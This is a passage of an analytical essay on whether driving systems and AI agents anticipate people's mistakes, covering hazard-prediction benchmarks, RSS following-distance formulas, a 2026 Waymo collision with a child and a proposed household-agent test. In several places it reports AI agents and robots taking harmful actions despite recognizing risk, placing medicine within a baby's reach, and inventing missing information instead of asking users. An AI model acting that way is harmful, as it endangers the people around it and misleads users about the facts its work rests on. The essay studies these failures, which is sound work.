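The model that always warns is three seconds better on warning time alone, but its warnings carry no information. Averaging over thresholds makes the problem worse, because almost any model warns near the start of the clip when the threshold is very low. Comparing models at the same false alarm rate would be fairer. Another option is to measure average precision separately at fixed times before the accident. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes NEXAR-Collision, a dashcam dataset that uses this measure and also marks when an alert should come.

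Even the selective model would be hard to use on a real road. It raises an alarm in 10% of harmless clips, so if one clip in a thousand led to an accident, it would give about 125 false alarms for every correct one. Precision looks much better on test sets with many accidents than it would in ordinary driving.

An experiment in which AI models noticed coming crashes more than a second before people did shows why false alarms matter. Two small open models, LLaVA-7B and MoE-LLaVA, judged frames from five videos of crashes between human-driven cars. On average, they flagged danger 1.13 and 1.33 seconds earlier than the human drivers. But the researchers had picked videos in which the drivers failed to avoid a crash. They included no harmless videos, so they could not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged the first frame of every video would have seemed even faster than the models.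 The same models also judged five crashes of partly automated cars, and some of their early warnings had little to do with danger. In one video, both models were counted as detecting the danger in the first frame, where one of them had described a sign telling drivers to keep right.

*VAGNet* (2026) presents a specialized model that analyses the whole picture without separately identifying each vehicle, and reports that it predicts accidents more accurately and earlier than previous methods on four datasets. But a good overall score can include warnings that come too late to help. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) shows two accident videos in which the researchers' model and its closest rival gave no warning beforehand. In one, both models reacted only after a truck had begun to tilt or swing round, and in the other, the vehicle that caused the collision was out of view. The researchers'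 model also raised a false alarm at a traffic light that had just turned green, when a white car began to move while the car ahead of it was still stationary. An experienced driver might well watch the white car, but would probably expect it to stop.

### Comparing models with people

Few of these benchmarks include people who took the same test. In one of the earliest comparisons, *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model, to rate the risk in 210 still pictures of German roads. About 650 people had already rated each picture. The best prediction combined the model's average answer across many versions of the question with measurements from an object detector, and it correlated with the human ratings at 0.83. A formula based only on the number of people in the picture, the size of nearby objects and the car's speed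 had already reached 0.75. The study shows that the model could predict which roads look risky to people, but it didn't test whether the model could foresee what would happen on them.

Brusnicki and colleagues tested eight people on their questions about motion, speed and direction. The best person scored 65% and the best model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 57%. The gap partly depends on how people saw the frames. Five watched an animation, while three saw the frames laid out in one picture, as the models did. According to the results table, those three scored 54%, 57% and 63%, so the best model was about level with them. The 63% is doubtful, because the table lists identical scores in every category for one of the people who watched the animation. People had a clearer lead in judging whether the car was speeding up or slowing down, which matters for noticing that someone is not going to stop.

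The same study shows that a test can easily underestimate a model. GPT-4o scored 42%, well below GPT-4o mini's 55%, because it often chose "none of the above". Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to answer more than 90% of the time, so the researchers dropped it. But in *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 57.4% on 6,650 questions about still pictures of driving scenes, so its refusals had more to do with how the questions were asked than with an inability to interpret traffic.

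GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, scored highest on Tang and colleagues' test, with 64.8%. It scored 92.5% on weather and lighting but only 46.4% on spotting special circumstances such as roadworks or an accident, and 57.0% on choosing the best action. Experienced drivers wrote the answer key, but no separate group of drivers took the test. Some questions about the best action may have more than one defensible answer, so even a good driver might not score close to 100%.

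People may also disagree more than an answer key suggests. Cusipuma, Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Robusto-1 Dataset*, showed seven five-second clips from Peru to nine people and six models and asked 15 questions about each. They compared the pattern of answers rather than marking them right or wrong. The people largely agreed on multiple-choice questions, such as whether the situation was hazardous. Their answers varied widely when they were asked what would have had to happen for the driver to crash, but the models' answers were very similar. Asking six models what might go wrong therefore produces less varied answers than asking six drivers. If the models all overlook the same possibility, their agreement will make a poor prediction look reliable.

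Ryu and Wallraven's comparison is a better guide to anticipation because both the drivers and the models had to predict accidents. The drivers beat the models on the later clips.

### Results from newer models

The most informative results for stronger models come from *PaSBench-Video* (June 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models watching streamed video give timely safety warnings. It includes 259 videos in which nothing dangerous happens. Because it isn't a driving exam, its scores can't be compared with the British pass mark. The table shows how often four models warned correctly at the strictest setting in one set of hazardous videos. The last column combines the false alarm rates for three sources of harmless video.

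| Model | Correct, counting only the first warning | Correct, counting any warning | Harmless videos with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 93.9% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.4% | 39.4% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.2% | 27.3% | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly perfectly when any warning counted, but its score fell by almost half when only the first one did. It also gave a false alarm in more than four out of five harmless videos. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.3% when any warning counted, behind the less expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 54.5%.

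The two Gemini models may differ mainly in how readily they warn. By the benchmark's most lenient count, Gemini 3.1 Pro warned of 97.0% of the dangers and Gemini 3 Flash of 63.6%. Combined with their false alarm rates, these figures give both models a d′ of about 0.95, which suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better at telling dangerous videos from harmless ones and warned on less evidence. The estimate is rough, because the percentages imply that there were only 33 hazardous videos, and the harmless videos may have differed from them in other ways.

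The results also suggest that not every model warns too readily. GPT-5.4 missed most of the dangers at the strictest setting, though it also gave false alarms in nearly a third of the harmless videos. All of these models were at least six months old by December 2026, and models are improving quickly, so these scores are a poor guide to how the newest ones would perform.

A model can also detect a hazard but answer questions about it incorrectly. *Commit2Drive* (November 2026) examines ORION, a driving model with separate parts for perceiving the scene and for answering questions about it. In a driving simulator, the perception part correctly judged whether there was a hazard in 95.5% of the frames scored, but the answers to a question about the same hazard were correct in only 87.0%. The two disagreed in 12.9% of the frames, and the answer was wrong in 84% of the disagreements that the researchers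 could score. Disagreements were about four times as common in complex scenes as in simple ones. A question-and-answer test could therefore fail a driving system that had detected the hazard and could have braked for it.

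## How self-driving cars allow for other people's mistakes

Recognizing a hazard helps only if the car then drives differently. A self-driving car that has detected the man with the phone can slow down or move away from the kerb before he gets there, or it can hold its speed and brake hard when he steps out. It might avoid him either way, so a count of collisions would not show whether it had acted in advance.

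*SENSE-VAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual events on the road, illustrates the difference with a publicly shared clip of a commercial self-driving car. A scooter rider ahead of the car drifts towards the kerb, loses balance and falls into the road. The car swerves into the next lane and misses the rider. *SENSE-VAD* classes the swerve as a reaction to the fall, because an attentive driver might have slowed down and left more room on seeing the drift. That reading is reasonable, but the video can't show what the software had predicted, and a car that had already checked that the next lane was clear would have looked much the same.

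### Slowing down before anything goes wrong

The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed. It can allow for a mistake by considering several things that each road user might do. Prediction software gives each possible path a probability, and the planner compares its own options across all of them. If path *k* has probability *pₖ*, and *C(a, k)* is the cost of taking action *a* when the road user follows path *k*, then

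*expected cost of a = Σ pₖ C(a, k)*

Here are some invented costs for the man with the phone:

| | He stays on the pavement | He steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Car holds its speed | 0 | 1,000 |
| Car slows down | 5 | 20 |

If *p* is the probability that he steps out, slowing down is better when 1,000*p* is more than 5(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, which means when *p* is above about 0.5%. A planner that prepared only for his most likely path would not slow down for him until *p* passed 50%. The costs therefore determine how much evidence of danger the car needs before it slows, much as the response criterion does for a human driver.

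The result also depends on the probabilities. If the prediction software uses only the man's position and speed, his phone makes no difference to the forecast. Forecasting is harder when other people respond to what the car does, so some planners include a model of how human drivers behave. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) checked one such model against 3,279 lane changes by human drivers on a fairly busy motorway. Even after training on each lane change, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases under the same conditions. That was one model from five years ago, but a planner that relied on it would have prepared for the wrong mistakes.

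A richer description of the scene doesn't necessarily improve the driving either. *Vision and Language* reports an experiment that gave a planner CLIP's summary of the whole scene, using driving data from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. The planned paths became no more accurate. Instructions like those a passenger might give, referring to things visible in the scene, helped more, preventing some rare but severe planning failures.

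Someone hidden behind a van has no visible path to forecast. The planner can instead assume that a person is there and choose a speed at which the car could stop in time. If the person would first become visible at distance *s*, and the car takes time *t* to start braking at deceleration *a*, the highest speed from which it can stop is

*v = a(√(t² + 2s/a) − t)*

If a child would come into view 8 m ahead and the car starts braking after 0.3 s at 7 m/s², the car can pass the van at up to 8.7 m/s (19 mph) and still stop in time. If moving further from the van would bring the child into view at 11 m, the limit rises to 10.5 m/s (23 mph), so changing position can reduce how much the car needs to slow down.

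In some older examples from Waymo, cars braked only once the other vehicle's error was visible. In one simulated event in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign. The software predicted that it would enter the car's lane and braked fully, cutting the speed from 44 mph to 31. In two other events, something blocked the view of a vehicle that was about to pull out. The simulated car slowed by 23 mph and began to swerve in one, but had no time to slow much in the other. A lower speed on the approach might have helped there, but better prediction of the vehicle's path once it was visible would not have.

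### The minimum distance to the car ahead

A planner can also leave enough room for a worst case without predicting whether it will happen. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turned this idea into mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, intended RSS as a precise interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others.

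The simplest rule concerns following another car. Suppose the front car is travelling at speed *v_f* and brakes as hard as the model allows, at *b_max*. It stops after

*v_f²/2b_max*

The rear car is travelling at *v_r* and takes a response time *ρ* to start braking. In the worst case it is still accelerating at *a* during that time, so it covers *v_rρ + ½aρ²* and reaches a speed of *v_r + aρ*. It then brakes at *b_min*, the least braking that the rules permit, and covers another *(v_r + aρ)²/2b_min*. To avoid a collision, the initial gap has to be at least the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

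*d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max*

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing the places where the cars stop is enough, because *b_min* is smaller than *b_max*. Once the two cars are going at the same speed, the front car slows faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 30 mph (13.4 m/s). The front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 5 m/s². The minimum gap is 6.7 + 0.25 + 20.7 − 11.2, or about 16.5 m, which the rear car covers in 1.2 seconds at 30 mph.

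If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond within *ρ* and then brake at *b_min* or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this rule to prove that the rear car never hits the front one. Each dangerous episode starts from a gap that is just large enough, and the required braking ends it without a collision. The same reasoning applies to every later episode.

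The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *b_max*. If it braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it would stop in 2.2 m less. A rear car that braked at only the minimum rate would hit it at 4.7 m/s (11 mph), though one that braked at 7 m/s² would still stop in time. A developer could allow for any braking by the front car by assuming that it can stop instantly, but the minimum gap would then be 27.7 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to choose the values, since these determine which mistakes a car has to allow for.

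Road conditions can also make the assumptions wrong. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe distance on an icy hill is very different from that on a flat, dry road, and that a car can become unsafe even while everyone follows the rules. Suppose the rear car reaches a patch of ice on which it can brake at only 1.5 m/s², while the front car is already on dry road beyond it. With the other values unchanged, the minimum gap rises from 16.5 m to about 65 m, so the rear car would need to start dropping back before it reached the ice.

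Unlike forecasting, a fixed margin protects against some mistakes that nobody predicted. But the formula gives the same distance whether the driver in front is paying attention or looking for a parking space. An experienced driver might leave more room in the second case.

### Which mistakes a car may ignore

RSS also has rules for pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of someone standing in a residential street, who might start moving in any direction. Assuming a half-second delay, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², that person could move 50 cm before stopping again. For someone already walking at 1.4 m/s, like the man with the phone, the same calculation gives 2.4 m.

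Under RSS, what the car must do about a pedestrian depends on who has priority. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority, so the car must be able to stop before it reaches any spot he could get to. On some other roads, the car may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. If he steps out anyway, the car must brake if it still has room to stop. If it doesn't have room, he is responsible for the collision. These rules are the same whether he is looking at his phone or at the traffic.

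The rule for hidden people is more permissive. A car must allow for anyone who might be out of sight, unless the resulting situation would be "unreasonable". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a parked car as unreasonable, so the car may assume that it won't happen. The maximum speed that the car assumes for hidden road users can vary by place, however. A regulator could decide that cars near a school must allow for a child running out, and under the same mathematics, they would then have to slow down.

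RSS does require a car to compensate for some errors. When another driver creates a dangerous situation and fails to correct it, the car must brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another accident. The car plans this manoeuvre by assuming that the other vehicle will carry on as it is. RSS imposes this duty only once the situation is dangerous, so the car doesn't have to act on earlier clues that a driver might make a mistake.

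The engineering association IEEE addressed the choice of assumptions more generally in its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846. The standard covers common situations, such as following a vehicle, crossing a junction and passing places where someone may be hidden. For each, it lists what a safety model must make reasonable assumptions about, such as how fast other people might be going, how hard they might brake and how long they might take to respond. It does not set the values, so two developers can use the same list and still leave very different safety margins.

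RSS and IEEE 2846 both describe foreseeable behaviour mainly through limits on movement. English courts consider how common a mistake is in the circumstances, which is why the court in *Boardman v MoD* expected a driver to allow for children. A developer could reflect this by assuming that hidden pedestrians may move faster outside a school. Clues such as a phone or a glance over the shoulder are harder to express as limits on speed or braking, and many clues in hazard perception tests are of this kind.

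### Comparing a car with a modelled driver

Regulators must also decide how well a car should cope when somebody makes a mistake. Many use an imaginary human driver as the standard. UN Regulation 157, which has applied since 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires them to avoid collisions that a "competent and careful" driver could have prevented. UN negotiators have since based a broader regulation on automated driving on the same standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government plans to bring the Act's full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

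*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risk in good time and "competent" as handling a critical situation skilfully. It also warns that too careful a reference driver would make cars too slow to be useful. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that virtual tests focus on avoiding collisions and lack a comprehensive way to judge good driving.

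The original driver model in the UN regulation mostly measures competence. When another car cuts in, the driver perceives a risk only after that car has moved 37.5 cm from its usual position in the lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A later amendment added a second model, in which the driver can anticipate a collision and brake in proportion to the risk, but this driver still responds to how nearby vehicles are moving and not to the presence of a school.

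*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares Waymo's software with NIEON, a model of a reference driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". In the tests, another road user starts the conflict and the Waymo has to respond. The comparison covers collisions overall and collisions that would cause injury.

The model's response time comes from data on people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. It depends on the ramp-up time *U*, which is how long the evidence of a conflict takes to build up:

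*response time = α + βU*

With invented values of 0.3 s for *α* and 0.8 for *β*, the modelled driver responds after about 0.5 s if a child runs out and the evidence builds up in 0.2 s. The response takes 1.9 s if a car drifts gradually across the centre line and the evidence takes 2 s to build up. Waymo can make the test harder by lowering *α*, which is like choosing a driver who reacts faster from the human population.

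This standard is demanding in one respect, because no real driver is always sober and looking in the right direction. But it times the driver's response only from when evidence of a conflict appears. If Waymo starts the modelled driver at the same speed and in the same position as its own car, the comparison can't show whether a careful person would have approached more slowly. Waymo also assesses its cars in other ways, so its safety programme as a whole may not have this limit.

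More elaborate models of human drivers don't necessarily remove the limit. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) fitted one model to human behaviour in two situations: a conflict with the vehicle in front, and an oncoming vehicle that strayed into the driver's lane. It then tested the model, with the same settings, on a third situation in which another vehicle failed to give way. This is a good check on whether the model generalizes to new emergencies, but testing caution would also require scenes in which people slow down and no emergency follows.

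### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The empty car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo, moved to the front of it and crossed quickly behind a large Chevrolet SUV. The Waymo braked from 17 mph but hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

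The car does not seem to have been speeding when it hit her. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* raised the possibility of speeding because a local rule limits drivers to 15 mph in school zones when children are present. But according to the NTSB, the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. The published facts don't establish whether the car was going slowly because of the school or because it was still accelerating after the turn.

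Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick braking made the collision much less dangerous.

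Both figures assume an initial speed of 17 mph. If the car and the modelled human brake equally hard, at 7 m/s², the difference between them comes from the car starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner. A slightly lower initial speed would have made a similar difference. Because braking distance rises with the square of speed, a car that could slow from 17 mph to 6 in the available distance could have stopped from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. The modelled human, with slower reactions, could have stopped from between 12 and 14 mph, depending on response time. These estimates are rough, partly because the girl was moving too, but they suggest that a driver with ordinary reactions who had slowed by another 3 to 5 mph could have avoided the collision, whereas the Waymo's faster reactions only made it less severe.

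Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's comparison measures the response to a child who has already appeared and leaves out how cautiously the car should have been driving beforehand. He applies the same reasoning to a collision six days earlier, in which a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door that a driver had just opened. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but if the driver had only just parked, a careful person might have expected the door to open and moved over.

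There were warning signs in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, all during the normal drop-off period. The girl was hidden, so anticipating her required what Crundall calls environmental prediction, the kind that novice drivers find hardest. Under the original RSS rules, the car could have assumed that no hidden pedestrian would run out.

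A careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph, but this is less certain. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman says that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the need for a panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of drop-off or taking another route. He may be right, but the car was already 8 mph below the limit, and he cites no measurements of how fast experienced drivers pass a queue like this one. Hindsight also makes the gap in front of the girl's car look more important than it would have among the other gaps in the queue. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

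Police said the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That supports the view that she made a mistake, but children outside a school make this mistake often enough that drivers should allow for it. The dispute is about how much to allow, and Waymo's 14 mph figure doesn't settle it because the calculation takes the car's speed as given.

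Five days after the collision, NHTSA began investigating whether the car had exercised appropriate caution. It later asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before the impact, the car's planned path, and the paths the car had predicted for other road users. It also asked how the software detects children and groups of children. The published copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. The requested records could show whether the software had responded to the school traffic before the girl appeared. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary findings in March 2026.

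### What a low crash rate can hide

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. According to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

A self-driving car can achieve this reduction in crashes without anticipating mistakes especially well, because it never drives drunk or tired, can watch in every direction at once, and brakes quickly. To take invented percentages, suppose sober, attentive driving within the rules prevents half of human drivers' injury crashes, faster reactions prevent 40% of the rest, and better anticipation prevents 40% of what then remains. That leaves 18% of the crashes (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). But if sober, attentive driving within the rules prevented 70% of crashes,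 faster reactions could bring the remainder down to the same 18% (0.3 × 0.6) without any better anticipation. We can't tell from the total reduction which version is closer to the truth.

Crash totals also combine different driving conditions and versions of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can build up easy miles on empty roads and that a change to the planning software may introduce new errors. Waymo's comparison with similar human drivers addresses part of the problem of easy miles, but a record collected over several years is still only indirect evidence about the latest version of the software.

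Looking at near misses as well as crashes gives more detail, but the results can depend on the measure used. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in 108 runs in which another vehicle encroached on its lane. The system had no collisions. Its driving was rated "ultra-conservative" in 71 runs based on time to collision, which is how soon the vehicles would meet if they carried on as they were, but "aggressive" in 55 runs based on the smallest gap between the vehicles. At least 18 runs must therefore have received both labels, so a single measure of caution could be misleading.

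Some poor decisions don't show up in crash statistics. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of school bus safety rules, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may run across the road. A car that drives past has failed to allow for that mistake, even if no child appears. Koopman quotes Waymo's response to earlier violations in Texas, that none had led to a collision.

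Two days after NHTSA opened that inquiry, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets a week later. Waymo had already notified NHTSA (2026) in June of a recall covering 3,871 of its driving systems because the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone.

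## Designing a test for AI agents that work among careless people

Outside driving, researchers have mostly tested three abilities separately: predicting what people will do, recognizing a danger, and stepping in at the right moment. An AI agent in a home or office needs all three. If a household robot sees a man start heating oil and then leave the room with his phone, it has to judge whether he will come back in time, work out what will happen if he doesn't, and act before the oil catches fire.

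### Do language models expect people to make mistakes?

Language models tend to overestimate how rationally people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict what a person would choose in thousands of choices between gambles that real people had already faced. They compared the predictions and the real choices with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices correlated with the rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 but with people's choices at only 0.61. Its predictions were closer to people's choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose instead.

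People seem to make the same assumption about one another. In a second experiment, GPT-4o inferred what people wanted from their choices, and its inferences correlated with those of human participants at 0.97. A panel of ordinary people may therefore overlook the same mistakes as a model, so test designers should base the correct answers on what happened.

Other tasks give similar results. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models predicted people's answers to ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. The predictions were skewed towards the correct answers, and one model predicted that most people would get all ten right. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues used a game in which each player chooses a number and the one closest to a set fraction of the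 average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and numbers run from 0 to 100, perfect reasoners all choose 0, but 0 usually loses against real people. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they overestimated how logically their opponents would play.

More capable models won't necessarily be better at anticipating people's mistakes. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger, more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. The study measured the models' own answers, though, and a model that reasons well could still learn to predict people who don't.

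Training on human data is one way to teach an agent to anticipate people's mistakes. *Centaur* (2024) describes a language model trained on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialized psychological models did, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical doubts about whether such predictions show that the model works like a human mind. Those doubts matter less for a robot, because its predictions only have to be right.

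A bigger limitation is that none of these experiments measured carelessness. Someone who takes the certain $5 may simply dislike risk. Participants in experiments are also usually focused on the task, unlike a man who forgets a pan because he is thinking about something else.

### Recognizing a danger and acting on it

An AI agent can identify an action as risky and still take it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 simulated tasks in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting a user's files without checking whether they mattered. Asked whether a case described in general terms was risky, the models answered yes more than 98% of the time. Given the full record, they identified the risk in 78% of cases on average. When the researchers cut the record just before the risky step and let the models continue,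 the models acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

The test's design partly explains the size of that drop. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on the questions. The researchers also kept only cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, which probably lowered the scores for acting safely. But the models did not use everything they knew. When a second copy of the model checked each proposed action, using a general summary of the situation, Claude 3.5's rate of safe action rose from 18.3% to 79.6%.

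Current models have the same problem. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, had twelve models control a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes where following an instruction would cause harm. "Close the microwave", for instance, is a harmless request unless a cat is in the way of the door. Separately, the researchers showed the models the same scenes and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. Here are the results for four of the models:

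| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger when acting | Caused the harm when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

In the remaining episodes, the robot neither refused because of the danger nor caused the harm, often because it failed at the task. In about half of the harmful episodes across all twelve models, the model never mentioned the hazard or whoever was at risk. The researchers asked about risk only in hazardous scenes, so the first column doesn't show how often the models would call a harmless scene risky.

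The scenes that came closest to testing whether a model can foresee a mistake were ones where the robot had to put medicine or a cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. The harm happens only if somebody else then acts, for instance if the baby picks up the bottle. The models refused in only 6.7% of these episodes and created the danger in 61.1%. In one, Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", so it took care not to hit the child but didn't guard against what the child might do next.

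Better vision alone would not solve this. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) reports on three models that judged 60 pairs of images. Each model correctly answered a question about what was visible in both images for 48 to 51 pairs, but correctly judged whether both were safe for only 15 to 28.

### Stepping in at the right moment

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, turned reports from American emergency departments into short AI-generated videos. Five people watched each video and marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. After dropping videos on which the raters disagreed too much, they had 94 with a realistic injury and 193 without. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment were off by 0.75 seconds on average. But the videos show the scene becoming dangerous, so a model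 could work backwards from the injury, while a robot in a kitchen has to decide before it knows what will happen.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models two seconds of video at a time. The 438 videos showed household robots, not people, doing something dangerous. Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 93.6% of the videos, but in 66.9% the alarm came before there was any sign of danger. It came at the best time in only 14.8%.

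The researchers set the deadline for stepping in at 200 milliseconds before the harm became unavoidable, but their own warning system, which they designed to be fast, took 3.1 seconds to respond. The deadline therefore has to depend on how long a particular agent takes to think and act. It is also hard to mark consistently. The labellers disagreed enough about 238 of the videos that the researchers had to arrange a second round.

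A model that judges scenes well may still give poor warnings. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested models on recordings of real robots and sorted the models' warnings into actionable, too early, too late and missed. Of the three open models, Qwen was best at judging whether a situation was safe, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several set-ups.

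False alarms are as common in homes and workplaces as on the road. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested 17 models on 100 pairs of similar images, such as a person receiving CPR and a trainee practising on a mannequin. The models recognized between 70% and 100% of the emergencies, but also called between 31% and 96% of the safe images dangerous. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) links false alarms about workers being struck on building sites to models relying on which objects usually appear together rather than where they are.

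### Users who get things wrong

Agents that work on computers often get their information from people, who can be mistaken. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a failure in which an agent believes a user's loose description of a device's state, although it has a tool to check it. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) describes agents that recognize a problem with a request but invent the missing information instead of asking the user. These agents need only allow for the common mistake of saying something inaccurate, not foresee an unusual one.

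*AgentPerturb* (2026) tests this systematically. It takes tasks that agents can complete and changes the input, including what the user says, so that some of it is missing, redundant or incorrect, while the goal stays the same. It then measures how much worse the agents do.

An agent should not step in at every error, because some errors get corrected anyway. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that AI agents using computers and the web recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors, often within a few steps. People may not recover at the same rate, but a test for agents that work with them should include slips that people catch themselves.

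### Collecting and marking the cases

A sound test would start with real incidents caused by ordinary carelessness. Hospitals, fire investigators and insurers hold records of accidents at home, where more than half of preventable deaths in the United States typically occur. The American system that Jindal and colleagues used collects about 500,000 injury reports a year, each with a short description. The descriptions rarely cover the minutes before an accident in detail, so designers would have to stage or simulate those moments. Computer logs are more convenient because they often record every step before an error.

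However, accident files leave out carelessness that causes no harm, such as when a man leaves hot oil unattended but comes back in time. Designers would also need recordings of ordinary life to estimate how often a precursor leads to harm. Otherwise they could not tell foreseeable negligence from a mistake that hardly anyone makes.

In this constructed case, with invented times, a robot is emptying the dishwasher while a man cooks. The second column shows what happened, and the third shows a matching scene in which nothing goes wrong.

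| Time | Careless version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The man puts a pan of oil on high heat | The same |
| 2:00 | His phone rings | The same |
| 2:10 | He walks out to the garden, talking, without looking back at the pan | He stands in the doorway, talking, and keeps glancing at the pan |
| 2:40 | The record stops here for the prediction question | The record stops here for the prediction question |
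| 4:00 | He is still in the garden | He comes back and turns the heat down |
| 7:00 | It becomes too late to prevent a fire | He is eating |

The designers first mark the precursor, which is the man leaving at 2:10 without turning the heat down. They then calculate

*last useful moment = moment when harm becomes unavoidable − time the agent needs*

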